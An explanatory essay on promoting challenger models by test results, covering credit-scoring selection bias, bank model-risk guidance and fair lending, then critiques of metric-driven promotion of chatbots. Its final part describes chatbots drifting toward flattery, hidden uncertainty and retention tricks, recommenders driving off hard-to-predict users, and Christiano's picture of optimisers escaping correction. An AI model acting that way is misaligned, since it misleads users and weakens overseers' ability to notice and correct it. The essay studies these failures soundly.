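When Fair, Isaac's analysts built their first scorecards, they had to decide how old a loan must be before they could call it good rather than, in Poon's phrase, "not yet bad", since it could still go bad a few months later. Lenders still have to choose a cutoff. *PDx* (Amed, Chan and Banerjee, 2025) describes a common definition of default as falling 90 days behind within 12 months of getting the loan. Under that definition, a model trained on the latest complete data has learned from people who borrowed at least a year ago.

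The delay also distorts any early look at a live test, because interest starts coming in before most of the defaults do. Suppose the $300 on the 500 extra loans arrives evenly over a year, each default loses $5,000, and only 5 of the 33 defaults happen in the first three months. By then the loans have brought in about $37,000 and lost $25,000, so the challenger seems to be $12,000 ahead, but by the end of the year it is $24,900 behind. A manager who stops the test as soon as the profit looks good will tend to promote strategies that lend too freely.

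Nolan's plan had separate measures for immediate, interim and final evaluation. Early figures, such as how many customers the call center reached and how many accepted a higher limit, can show that something has gone wrong with the test, but they are of little help in predicting who will repay.

Random assignment keeps the comparison fair if the economy changes during the test, but it doesn't ensure that the result will hold under conditions that didn't occur during the test. A challenger that lends more freely might beat the champion in two good years and do much worse than it in a bad third year. FICO recommends testing several challengers at the same time, partly because a lender that tests them one after another may wait years for each result.

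### The applicants nobody lent to

To do the calculation for the extra 500 borrowers, the lender needs their default rate, which it can't get from its own records if the champion always rejected such applicants. Reject inference methods estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid.

Some of these methods use other evidence about the rejected applicants, such as the proxy repayment records that lenders commonly use. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) infers the missing outcomes for selected rejected applicants and adds them to the training data. *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models* (Barakova, Glennon and Palvia) found from a national sample of credit bureau records that ignoring rejected applicants significantly affected the accuracy of forecasts. But *Sample selection bias in credit scoring models* (Banasik, Crook and Thomas, 2003)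 found only a minimal difference in classification accuracy between a model built on accepted applicants and one built on everyone.

These results may be compatible, because a model can separate likely payers from likely defaulters well enough while getting a particular group's default rate slightly wrong. In the example, though, a slight error would change the decision. With a loss of $4,000, the extra loans make money at a default rate of 6.6% and lose money at 7.1%, and any method of inferring the behavior of people who never got a loan is unlikely to be accurate to half a point.

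The missing applicants cause another problem, which is easier to overlook. If a lender compares two scores on past loans that were all approved by the champion, the comparison favors the challenger, even though it seems fair or tilted toward the champion. *Selection Bias in Credit Scorecard Evaluation* (Hand and Adams, 2011) demonstrates this. Everybody in the sample has a high champion score, because the lender rejected applicants with low ones. The data therefore exclude the bad borrowers the champion screened out, and the champion's scores are less able to separate good borrowers from bad among those who remain. The challenger's scores still cover a wider range. The same problem arises in judging how well an entrance exam predicts grades by studying only the students who passed it.

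Hand and Adams illustrated this with personal loans from a large British bank. They built an old model with 6 variables and a new one with 15, and tested both on 22,000 loans whose outcomes they knew. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Test sample | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| The 80% of borrowers with the best old scores | 0.633 | 0.661 |
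| All borrowers | 0.681 | 0.676 |

The new model looked better on the borrowers that the old model would have approved, but it was slightly worse on the full set of borrowers. In simulations with two scores that were equally good for the whole population, the false advantage grew as the lender became stricter and as the two scores became less alike. A lender misled in this way pays for new software and staff training without any benefit.

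A live test avoids this if the lender randomly assigns applicants before either strategy has approved or rejected them, and then compares the profit from each whole group. The challenger approves some applicants the champion would have rejected, and the lender sees how those loans perform. If the lender assigns only applicants the champion has already approved, the test still leaves out everyone the champion rejected.

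Even a good live test can't show whether applicants rejected by both strategies would have repaid. Ditrich's *Selection Bias Reduction in Credit Scoring Models* mentions VantageScore's recommendation to lend to some of those near the cut-off and wait to see whether they repay. Lenders will want to keep that group small because they expect to lose money on it.

### When to stop testing and switch

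A longer test is more reliable, but if the challenger is better, the lender loses money every month it keeps the champion. *The Challenger* (Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues, 2025) studies this trade-off when a lender gains access to new data, such as applicants' other bank accounts. The champion learned from many old loans that lack this data. The challenger can use the data but has few new loans to learn from, so it starts out weak and improves as more loans come in. At each review, the lender can switch to the challenger, discard it or keep collecting data.

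Let $T$ be the number of periods in which the lender expects to use either model, $n$ the number of loans per period, and $G(t)$ the extra gain per loan from a challenger trained on the data available at time $t$. The new data cost $c$ per loan and switching costs $c_s$ once. In the simplest version, the value of switching at time $t$ is

$$n(T-t)\,G(t)-cnT-c_s.$$

Only the first term depends on $t$, so the best time to switch is when $(T-t)\,G(t)$ is largest. For example, over a horizon of 24 months, a challenger might gain $2 per loan if trained after 3 months, $3 after 6 and $3.50 after 12. Multiplying each gain by the months left gives 42, 54 and 42, so the lender should switch after 6 months, even though waiting would give it a better model. The costs affect only whether switching is worthwhile at all.

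The best waiting time also depends on how fast the challenger learns. If the gap between its current and eventual performance shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the amount of data, the best waiting time grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the horizon. A horizon eight times as long then makes the best waiting time about four times as long.

In practice the lender doesn't know how the challenger will improve. Digalakis and colleagues tried several rules on 705,302 loans from the online lender LendingClub, with a challenger that added 22 variables to the champion's 7. The simplest rule is to evaluate the challenger once, on a date fixed in advance. This worked well when the date happened to be right and badly otherwise. The right date came after about 7,500 loans in a setting with a simple model that was expensive to train, and after about 31,500 with a more complex model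 that was cheaper to train. A second rule is to review the challenger repeatedly and decide as soon as the evidence looks clear enough. This rule sometimes rejected good challengers because their early results were noisy. The most reliable rule is to also estimate how fast the challenger is improving, with an allowance for error, and continue the test while further improvement might be worth the delay. Its profit was close to what a lender could earn by knowing in advance how the challenger would improve.

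These were simulations on loans that LendingClub had already made. The gain was a difference in AUC with an assumed monetary value, and the simulated lender could use borrowers' outcomes without waiting for them to repay. The timing rule is useful, but a real lender would have to add that wait and would still have no outcomes for rejected applicants.

Amed and colleagues ask how often a lender should test challengers against the champion. Their system, PDx, trains new challengers every month or quarter, using four kinds of model. Some challengers learn from all the data so far and others from a recent window. The system compares them with the champion on the most recent loans whose outcomes are known, and the model with the highest AUC becomes the champion, with some human review.

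On all three sets of loans in the study, PDx had a higher AUC after twelve rounds than a model left unchanged. It scored 0.701 against 0.679 on LendingClub's loans, 0.948 against 0.889 on American small-business loans, and 0.628 against 0.599 on Indian motorcycle and scooter loans. (For the Indian loans, the paper's summary gives 0.725, which doesn't match its monthly results or its stated gain of 3.1 points.) PDx slowed the decline on the Indian loans, but its AUC still fell from 0.688 in the second month to 0.628.

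Much of the improvement comes from retraining rather than from the contest. On LendingClub's loans, a lender that retrained the same kind of model every month on all its data would also have reached 0.701. The contest did help with the small-business loans. In the last quarter, the newest version trained on recent data scored 0.905, but PDx had kept the previous one, which scored 0.948.

This kind of champion-challenger contest involves no live test. PDx picks its winner on stored data about approved loans, a limitation that Amed and colleagues acknowledge. If a lender used each champion to decide whom to approve, the comparison would have the bias that Hand and Adams describe once those loans had matured, favoring the challengers, especially those least like the champion. Versions of one model retrained a month apart are probably similar enough for the effect to be small. Switching to a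 different kind of model is riskier, so the lender has more reason to pay for a live test before promoting the winner.

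## The bank validator's case that winning the test is not enough

Suppose a lender runs a live test, assigns applicants at random, waits two years to see who defaults, and finds that the challenger earned more. The test shows that the challenger did better with those applicants, in that economy, and with the bank's staff working as they did then. Before approving it, a bank validator also wants to know why it did better and what could end its advantage.

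### What validators ask for besides a win

American supervisors set out this position in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance divides validation into three parts. Outcomes analysis compares a model's forecasts with what happened, and includes evidence from live tests. The evaluation of conceptual soundness examines how the developers built the model and why. Ongoing monitoring tracks the model after it goes into use.

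When a bank adjusts a model, the supervisors recommend testing the forecasts of both the original and the adjusted version against actual outcomes, which they call parallel outcomes analysis. If the adjusted version doesn't do better, it probably needs more changes or a complete redesign before it replaces the original. A win is therefore close to necessary for promotion, but it isn't sufficient, because any material change must also go through the rest of validation. The analysis compares forecasts rather than profits, so a challenger that predicted defaults less accurately but led the lender to charge borrowers more might win the lender's test and fail this one.

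To judge conceptual soundness, reviewers ask whether the variables and assumptions make sense and whether the data resemble the bank's customers. They also change the inputs, sometimes to extreme values, and see how the output responds. For example, a challenger might give better scores to people who have recently opened several credit accounts, because in two good years most such people had rising incomes. This would help it win a test in a third good year. A reviewer who adds new accounts to an application and sees the predicted risk fall would ask for an explanation, and might suspect that these borrowers will be the first to default when credit becomes scarce. In *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, which draws on their experience of managing model risk, Sudjianto and Zhang (2024) favor variables whose effect a reviewer can understand and that runs in one direction, such as income,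 where a higher value generally improves a score.

Monitoring matters because a model may run for years after its test ends. Supervisors wanted banks to review each model at least once a year and to watch for changes in customers, products and markets. They also wanted banks to study overrides, in which staff reverse a model's decision. If overrides are frequent or consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision. A comparison of average profits wouldn't show what the staff had noticed.

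All this depends on what the Federal Reserve and OCC call effective challenge, which is critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. They need the right incentives and enough competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch has the wrong incentives, and one whose objections the head of lending can ignore has too little influence. The agencies doubted that the business side could do this itself, since people rarely question a result that benefits them and may believe a model carries little risk simply because its outcomes look favorable. Validators should therefore be able to reject a model or restrict its use, even if it is making money.

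### What changed in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation. It drops the passage on parallel outcomes analysis and the yearly review. It still includes comparison with other models as one of several ways to examine a model's design, and each bank decides how often to validate. Validation still normally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation if the bank considers controls such as limits on the model's use.

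The new guidance is explicitly non-binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for not following it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) calls this a deliberate departure, because examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law.

The agencies also left out generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, saying that both are new and changing quickly. Other AI models remain in scope. Banks should use their existing risk management to decide what controls the excluded systems need. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin to banks, announced that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of AI. For now, a bank has more supervisory advice to draw on when it replaces a twelve-variable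 scorecard than when it replaces the language model behind its customer-service chatbot.

The definition of model risk also changed, from the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs in 2011 to the potential for adverse *financial* consequences now. Suppose a challenger raises overdraft limits for people who then struggle for years to pay the interest but never default. The bank earns more, so under the new definition the borrowers' hardship counts as model risk only if it eventually costs the bank money through fines, lawsuits or lost customers.

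The extra word matters less than it might seem to, because the examples in the 2011 guidance were already all harms to the bank: financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to its reputation. A validator who worried about customers already had to explain why the bank should worry too. Damage to reputation was enough then, but now an estimate of what the harm will cost makes the case stronger. Consumer-protection law applies under either definition, and banks usually have separate compliance staff for it. The risk is that validators leave harm to customers to the compliance staff, and the compliance staff check only whether the model is legal.

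Britain has kept a broader approach. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its definition of model risk includes breaking the law and damaging the bank's reputation. The regulator expects developers to ensure that their data has no inappropriate bias. Potential bias, including bias with ethical or social implications, can also raise a model's complexity rating and so bring closer scrutiny. The regulator also expects each bank to make a named senior manager accountable for its whole system of managing model risk.

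| | SR 11-7 (US, 2011) | SR 26-2 (US, 2026) | SS1/23 (UK, 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model risk | Adverse consequences | Adverse financial consequences | Adverse consequences, including breaches of law |
| Old and new versions against actual outcomes | Important for adjusted models | No specific passage | Expected for material changes |
| Regular review | At least yearly | Depends on the model | Depends on the model's risk tier |
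| Generative AI | No specific passage | Out of scope | No exclusion; principles apply regardless of technology |

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority extends the comparison of old and new versions to models that retrain themselves, so that many small updates can't add up to a different model without anyone checking it. It also asks banks to consider applying its principles to complex decision rules that aren't strictly models. SR 26-2 excludes rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so it may not cover some of the rules in a lender's strategy.

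### When borrowers change and their records don't

A study of American mortgages supports the validators' claim that a model can predict well for years and then fail for a reason absent from its data. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) studied subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit records) issued between 1997 and 2006. Over that time, the share of new subprime loans that lenders sold to investors rose from about 30% to almost 85%.

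A lender that keeps a loan has a reason to find out things that don't appear on any form, such as whether the applicant's job is secure or whether an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Economists call this soft information. Investors can't verify it and won't pay for it, so a lender that sells its loans has little reason to collect it.

Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score. Eighty of them have a 5% chance of default, and the other 20 have a 40% chance. A loan officer interviews everybody and turns down the 20, so the bank's records show that people with this score default 5% of the time. Then the bank begins selling its loans and stops the interviews. All 100 get loans, and the default rate becomes

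$$0.8\times5\%+0.2\times40\%=12\%.$$

A model trained on the old records still predicts a 5% default rate, because the interview was never one of its inputs. With the $300 profit and $4,000 loss from the earlier lending example, a loan breaks even at a default rate of 7.0%, so these loans become unprofitable while the model still recommends them.

To check whether this had happened, Rajan and colleagues first looked at how lenders set interest rates. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios (the size of the loan relative to the value of the house) explained about 3% of the variation in rates. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, as one would expect if lenders had stopped using other information. The researchers then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold fewer of their loans, and used it to predict defaults on later loans. The model estimated the chance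 of default within two years from the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan and how fully the borrower had documented income and assets.

For loans made in 2004, the model predicted that about 6% would default, and 13.9% did. The errors were larger for people with low credit scores and small down payments, for whom soft information should matter most. They then grew quickly, as these figures in percentage points show:

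| Year of loan | Model fitted on 1997–2000 | Refitted on all earlier years | Refitted, with later house prices added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

The fall in house prices does not fully explain the model's error. The version in the last column used the change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan, which nobody could have known at the time, and it still predicted too few defaults. Even the version in the middle column used data a real lender would have lacked in 2006, when it would not yet have had two years of repayments on its 2005 loans.

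Two further checks point toward soft information. When the researchers fitted the model to earlier loans and predicted defaults on poorly documented ones from 1999 and 2000, before the large rise in loan sales, the average error was about zero. They also found that interest rates for borrowers with the same score moved closer together over time, especially at low scores. If cheaper funding had simply led lenders to accept riskier people, those rates should have spread out, with riskier borrowers paying more. These figures come from the 2009 draft, but the published version, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), reports the same systematic underprediction.

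Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, found something similar inside one large American bank. In 2005 the bank cut the salaries of about half the small-business loan officers in its New England division by 20% and added a bonus based mostly on how much they lent. The computer system that handled officers' personnel records determined who switched, so the assignment wasn't random, but the two groups' applications and loans had looked alike the year before. The officers on the new scheme made 31% more loans, and their loans were 15% larger. Their borrowers' recorded characteristics didn't change, yet the default rate rose by 24%. A default model lost its predictive power for this group, though it still worked for the other officers.

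The bank kept all these loans, so soft information can be lost even when loans aren't sold to investors. As a kind of guardrail, the bank also withheld officers' bonuses if reviewers found too many of their approvals unsatisfactory. The model still worked for loans of the usual size but failed for larger ones, which were outside the range of its training data. A validator can find that limitation by reading the documentation, before any loan defaults.

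Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, dispute the focus on loan sales. They used records of all kinds of mortgages made between 2004 and 2016, including both loans that lenders sold and loans they kept. Default models, including machine-learning models, often predicted badly for later loans, even after the private market for mortgage securities had collapsed. Kiefer and Mayock think this happens because the same facts about a borrower indicate different risks at different times. A small down payment, for example, is less risky when house prices are about to rise than when they are about to fall. Training on data from both good and bad years made the traditional model more stable, but did little to stabilize the machine-learning model they tried.

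Both explanations may be right about different periods, and both are reasons not to promote a model on a test result alone. In a 1999 test, the same loan officers would have screened applicants for both the champion and the challenger. Random assignment would have made the comparison fair, but both models would have looked better than they would have without the officers. In 2006, the challenger might still have been the better of the two even though both were approving loans that lost money.

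This is weaker evidence that validation would have helped, because none of these studies compares banks that validated carefully with banks that didn't. Rajan and colleagues also point out that capital regulations based on such models share the models' weakness. A good reviewer might have asked what the loan officers were contributing and what would happen if they stopped. But if Kiefer and Mayock are right, even an excellent reviewer can't tell from a model's design when its relationships will change, so a bank has to rely more on monitoring and on limits to how much it lends.

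### Equal profits, different refusals

Fair lending provides a different test of the validators' position, because here a model can be bad even if its predictions hold up. Suppose 8,000 applicants belong to group A and 2,000 to group B, and two models produce these results:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A approved | 5,100 (63.8%) | 4,900 (61.3%) |
| Group B approved | 900 (45.0%) | 1,100 (55.0%) |
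| Total approved | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Defaults | 240 | 240 |
| Profit at $4,000 per default | $768,000 | $768,000 |

A lender that looks only at profit and defaults would see a tie. This can happen because many people near the cut-off carry about the same risk, and models that use different variables rank them differently. For group B, though, the choice of model determines whether another 200 people get loans.

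Some lenders therefore search for what lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the same business purpose with less harm to a protected group. In one version, developers train many models with different variables or weights, discard those that perform clearly worse than the best, and compare the remaining models' approval rates by group. Outside mortgages, American lenders generally don't ask applicants their race, so they have to estimate it, for example from names and addresses.

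Such a search needn't cost the lender much. In the earlier lending example, with 10,000 applicants for each strategy, the standard error of the difference in profit was about $96,000. If Model 2 earned $20,000 less than Model 1 in the test, that would be very weak evidence that Model 1 was more profitable. Under a rule that always promotes the higher scorer, the lender would still pick Model 1 and turn away 200 more people from group B. The lender could reasonably choose Model 2 instead, accepting some risk of lower profit.

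Switching to a different model can improve predictions only so much. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) found that a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicts default less reliably for groups that lenders have traditionally underserved. This is mostly because these people's credit files contain too little information, which better prediction methods can't fix. A lender may need new data, such as bank account records, to tell which of these applicants would repay.

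### Fair-lending law in late 2026

Until 2026, federal rules gave lenders a legal reason to look for such alternatives. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending based on traits such as race and sex. Since 1977, the regulation that implements it had referred to an "effects test", also known as disparate impact. Under this test, a neutral-looking practice could be illegal if it harmed a protected group more than others and the lender could reasonably have met its business need in a less harmful way.

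The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule on April 22, 2026, five days after SR 26-2, that removed this test effective July 21. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the OCC had already deleted references to disparate impact from its guidance. The CFPB had also stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, which remains illegal, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

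Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) defends the change, arguing that the bureau's earlier theories of liability often went beyond the clear language of the act. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) objects that Congress, courts and regulators had consistently supported the effects test for 50 years.

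Courts may not accept the bureau's reading, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, a separate law that covers mortgages, and some states also allow such claims. A national mortgage lender therefore still has legal reasons to compare approval rates before it promotes a model. A lender that offers only credit cards or car loans has fewer, and because a profit-based test doesn't include this comparison, it happens only if someone there chooses to make it.

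### Slow, and sometimes a formality

People who build models usually reply that validation takes months and often finds little. The delay costs money. In the earlier example of when to switch, the best time to promote a challenger that gained $3 per loan was after 6 of 24 months, which left 18 months to benefit from it. Three more months of validation would leave 15 and lose a sixth of the gain. A bank that retrains its model every month can't repeat a full review each time, because the next version would be ready before the review finished.

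Davis Polk reports that many people saw the 2011 guidance as too prescriptive but unclear in important places. Google's *Applying Existing AI/ML Model Risk Management Guidance* argues that extensive, continuing tests of outcomes should be the main evidence for machine-learning models. Google sells AI services to banks, so it has a commercial interest in this position. But the argument is reasonable for models so complex that a reviewer can learn little from reading their specifications. The mortgage studies are a reason not to accept it fully, because outcome tests looked fine until the lending changed.

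Lenders can avoid much of the delay from validation. They have to wait a year or more for defaults anyway, so validators can check the data and the design before the live test starts and do the slower work while it runs. If a model is retrained often, validators can approve the retraining procedure once, set limits on how far a new version may differ from the last, and fully review any version that exceeds them. A thorough review would slow down a company that gets its test results in seven days, because it doesn't have that long wait.

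The complaint that validation becomes a formality is harder to answer. Sudjianto and Zhang insist that it is "not merely a regulatory checkbox", but their account includes long lists of checks for missing values, inconsistent formats and outliers. These checks are worth doing, but a team could complete all of them without asking what the loan officers knew that was missing from the model. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC suggested a better sign of influence, a pattern of cases in which validation led the bank to change a model or how it used one. If a bank's validators have reviewed 200 models and never changed, restricted or rejected any, either the developers are exceptionally good or the validators aren't challenging them much. The number of interventions is only a rough guide, and validators who knew that someone was counting could raise it with trivial objections.

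## The case that repeated promotion by a metric is itself optimization

A validator reviews one replacement at a time. Critics of promotion by test results worry more about long runs of replacements, in which every model may have won a fair test and passed an honest review. They argue that if a team keeps a change only when a metric rises, the team is searching for versions that score well on that metric, even if nobody trains a model on it.

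### Selection without training

Suppose a chatbot company tries 100 changes in a year. Some are new rounds of training, some are bug fixes, and some are edits to the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Hardly any are meant to raise retention. But a change to a language model usually has side effects. Rewriting one line of the instructions to handle a rare request, for example, can alter the answers to ordinary ones. One change may make the model slightly more agreeable. Another may make it less likely to say that it doesn't know something, or more likely to end an answer with a suggested next question. If these tendencies bring people back and the company keeps only the changes that raise retention, the tendencies will build up even though no engineer proposed them.

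Critics compare repeated promotion by a metric to evolution. The changes are the mutations, the A/B test determines which survive, and engineers make the next change to the surviving version. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike mutations, the changes usually have a purpose. Still, it explains how a company could end up with a model that is very good at retaining users without ever having decided to build one.

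Repeated promotion also resembles reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0. In a simple version, the model produces an answer, and the training program makes answers like it more likely if the reward is 1 and changes nothing if it is 0. Promotion works the same way on whole versions of the model, since the company keeps a change if the metric rises and discards it otherwise. But training repeats this step very many times, while each A/B test gives only one yes or no, so promotion is a much slower search.

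Some experimental evidence suggests that an added layer of selection can change how programs behave even when the underlying training is harmless. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) examined programs that could do better either by improving at the task or by changing the situations they would face later. A recommender, for instance, might drive away users whose tastes are hard to predict. Programs trained in the ordinary way didn't take this second route, but they often did when population-based training was added, which runs several copies side by side and replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. This outer loop resembles promotion, although it can make far more selections than a company running A/B tests on people.

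In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explains why such a search would favor some goals over others. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and measure which ones work, but can't use this method to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because no such measurement shows whether he decided well. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure soon afterwards, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between these goals and others by making it possible to try vastly more strategies. He expects people to notice some of the failures and improve their measures, which will work for a while. But he fears that the systems will eventually become too complicated for anyone to keep repairing them this way, and that there may be no single moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

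That last claim is a prediction about society as a whole, and the essay supports it with reasoning rather than data. Organizations have long pursued measurable goals such as sales and exam results, and the resulting distortions, though common, have often been corrected. It is harder to dispute that some goals are easier to measure than others. A seven-day test of two chatbots can measure how many people came back to each, but not how many made a better decision about their health or their job.

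### Four ways for a metric to come apart from its goal

Manheim and Garrabrant begin their account of Goodhart's law with someone who accepts every option that scores at or above a threshold on a metric. A promotion gate has the same structure, so all four of their variants of Goodhart's law can occur in it.

Regressional Goodhart arises because a metric is never exactly the goal. In their simplest model,

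$$M=G+\text{noise},$$

where $M$ is the metric and $G$ the goal, and an option with a high $M$ probably has a high $G$ but also lucky noise. Suppose that candidate changes have no effect on retention on average, and that their true effects vary as much as the test's sampling error does. A change that tests at +2% then has an expected true effect of only +1%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this the easiest variant to deal with, since Bayes' rule tells the team how far to discount the result. But part of the gap may have nothing to do with sampling. If people return to a chatbot partly because it helps them and partly because it sends them reminders, a gate on returning users will also select for reminders, however many users the test has.

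In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the model out of the range where people observed the relationship between the metric and the goal. For example, among a chatbot's early versions, the slightly warmer ones might keep more users and also help them more, because people explain their problems more fully to a friendly listener. After ten promotions, the model could be so warm that it agrees with whatever people tell it. Users still come back, but they get worse advice. The company's earlier data wouldn't show this, because it all came from versions for which more warmth was better. *Embedded Agency* points out that this variant is harder to anticipate, because behavior can change sharply with little warning.

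Causal Goodhart happens when a team acts on the metric without acting on whatever linked it to the goal. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from one participant in a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. A company finds that in past experiments, changes that raised engagement after 7 days also raised it after 60. A team then sends every user a notification every 7 days. Engagement at 7 days rises, but the notification doesn't strengthen the habits that used to link it to engagement at 60 days. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example about the length of a chatbot's answers. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so length correlates with quality, but a system that selects for length will get longer answers that are no better.

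Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish between selecting and intervening. A team that only picks among changes made for other reasons can run into the regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law. The causal variant becomes a danger once people start designing changes to move the metric.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with different aims. Suppose a lender's challenger wins its test partly because it gives lower scores to people who have recently applied for a lot of credit. After the promotion, loan brokers work this out and tell their clients to wait a few months before applying. The variable then predicts repayment less well, and the test couldn't have revealed this because nobody outside the lender had yet adapted to the new score. The other party can also be inside the company. For example, an engineer who earns a bonus for every launch might submit whichever of a dozen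 nearly identical versions happened to score best.

A larger experiment reduces sampling error but not the other errors. This is one reason experimenters and their critics can talk past each other, since much of the work in A/B testing goes into making sure that the metric really changed.

### What people stop working on

Even without bonuses, a promotion rule affects what engineers choose to build. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, but opponents expected teachers to drop whatever the tests didn't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking. The paper also mentions a South Carolina teacher who gave students the answers to a statewide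 test to improve her own performance rating.

Suppose the worker does some of the unmeasured task without any special reward for it, and set aside the worker's dislike of uncertain pay. The best bonus for each unit of measured work is then

$$B_1-kB_2,$$

where $B_1$ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, $B_2$ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and $k$ is how much unmeasured work each unit of measured work displaces. With $B_1=10$, $B_2=8$ and $k=0.5$, the bonus should be 6. With $k=1.5$ it should be −2, so the employer would do better to discourage the measured task. But if the tasks support each other, so that $k$ is −0.5, the bonus should rise to 14.

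Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the best contract can be a fixed wage. For example, a builder may have to divide limited attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and courtesy and care over details, which the homeowner can't. If a job done without any care is worthless and time spent on one task is as tiring as time spent on the other, any bonus for punctuality draws all the builder's attention away from care. A fixed wage is then better, provided the builder likes the work enough to put in some effort anyway.

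An engineer whose work ships only if it raises retention is in a similar position. A week spent making the chatbot more honest about its mistakes may produce a change that fails the gate or goes unnoticed, while a week spent improving the suggested questions may lead to a launch. In Agarwal and Ben-David's study, loan officers made more and worse loans once their bonuses depended on volume, which shows how strong such effects can be. But a promotion rule is a weaker incentive than a pay cut combined with a commission, and some work, such as making the model faster or fixing errors, both serves users and raises the metric. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy for conflicting tasks is to give the easily measured ones to one person and the rest to another, whose incentives are weaker.

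### Metrics that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) contains the most pessimistic formal result. In its model, people value several features of the world and always want more of each, but the features compete for limited resources. An optimizer keeps raising a score that counts only some of the features. As long as any uncounted feature is above its minimum, the optimizer can raise the score further by moving resources from that feature to a counted one. So if the process settles, every uncounted feature ends up at its minimum.

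Their main theorem says that, for any level of overall value, however low, optimizing the score will eventually bring overall value below that level if two conditions hold. An uncounted feature must be able to fall far enough, and, roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can satisfy the second condition, because each further gain in a counted feature is worth less while the losses elsewhere mount.

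Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The score counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 3 each and the other two at 6.4 each, and that nothing can fall below zero:

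| | Start | Best point | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and engagement quality | 3.0 each | 5.0 each | 7.1 each |
| Diversity and well-being | 6.4 each | 5.0 each | 0 each |
| Score | 6.0 | 10.0 | 14.1 |
| Overall value | 18.8 | 20.0 | 14.1 |

The score keeps rising, while overall value rises at first and then falls. A team that checked the relationship during the first few launches would correctly find that the score worked well for those launches.

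How much this should worry a company depends on whether the theorem's assumptions hold. The theorem assumes that nobody changes the score, but Bing replaced total queries with sessions per user when it saw the problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that overall value can keep rising if people update the score often enough to keep it on the features that matter most to them at the time, and if the system doesn't waste resources or change things faster than people can respond. Another remedy in the paper is to hold constant the features the score leaves out, which is difficult when nobody has a full list of them.

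The theorem also describes where the process ends but not how fast it gets there. In the example, overall value stays above its starting level until revenue and engagement quality each reach 6.4, so a company that stopped before then would have done no harm.

The assumption of fixed resources seems the least realistic for AI models, which have been improving quickly. If a better model let the squares add up to 200, even the most lopsided outcome, with 10 for each counted feature and nothing for the others, would total 20. That is more than the 18.8 at the start but far less than the 28.3 the new model could deliver. Users of such a product might be better off each year and still get far less than was possible, and comparing each model with last year's would not reveal the shortfall.

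The result also depends on the floor in the example. Diversity and well-being can't drop below zero, so overall value can't end below 14.1. At real companies, the law, bad publicity and users who leave in disgust limit how bad some features can get, but they are less likely to limit a harm that users don't notice.

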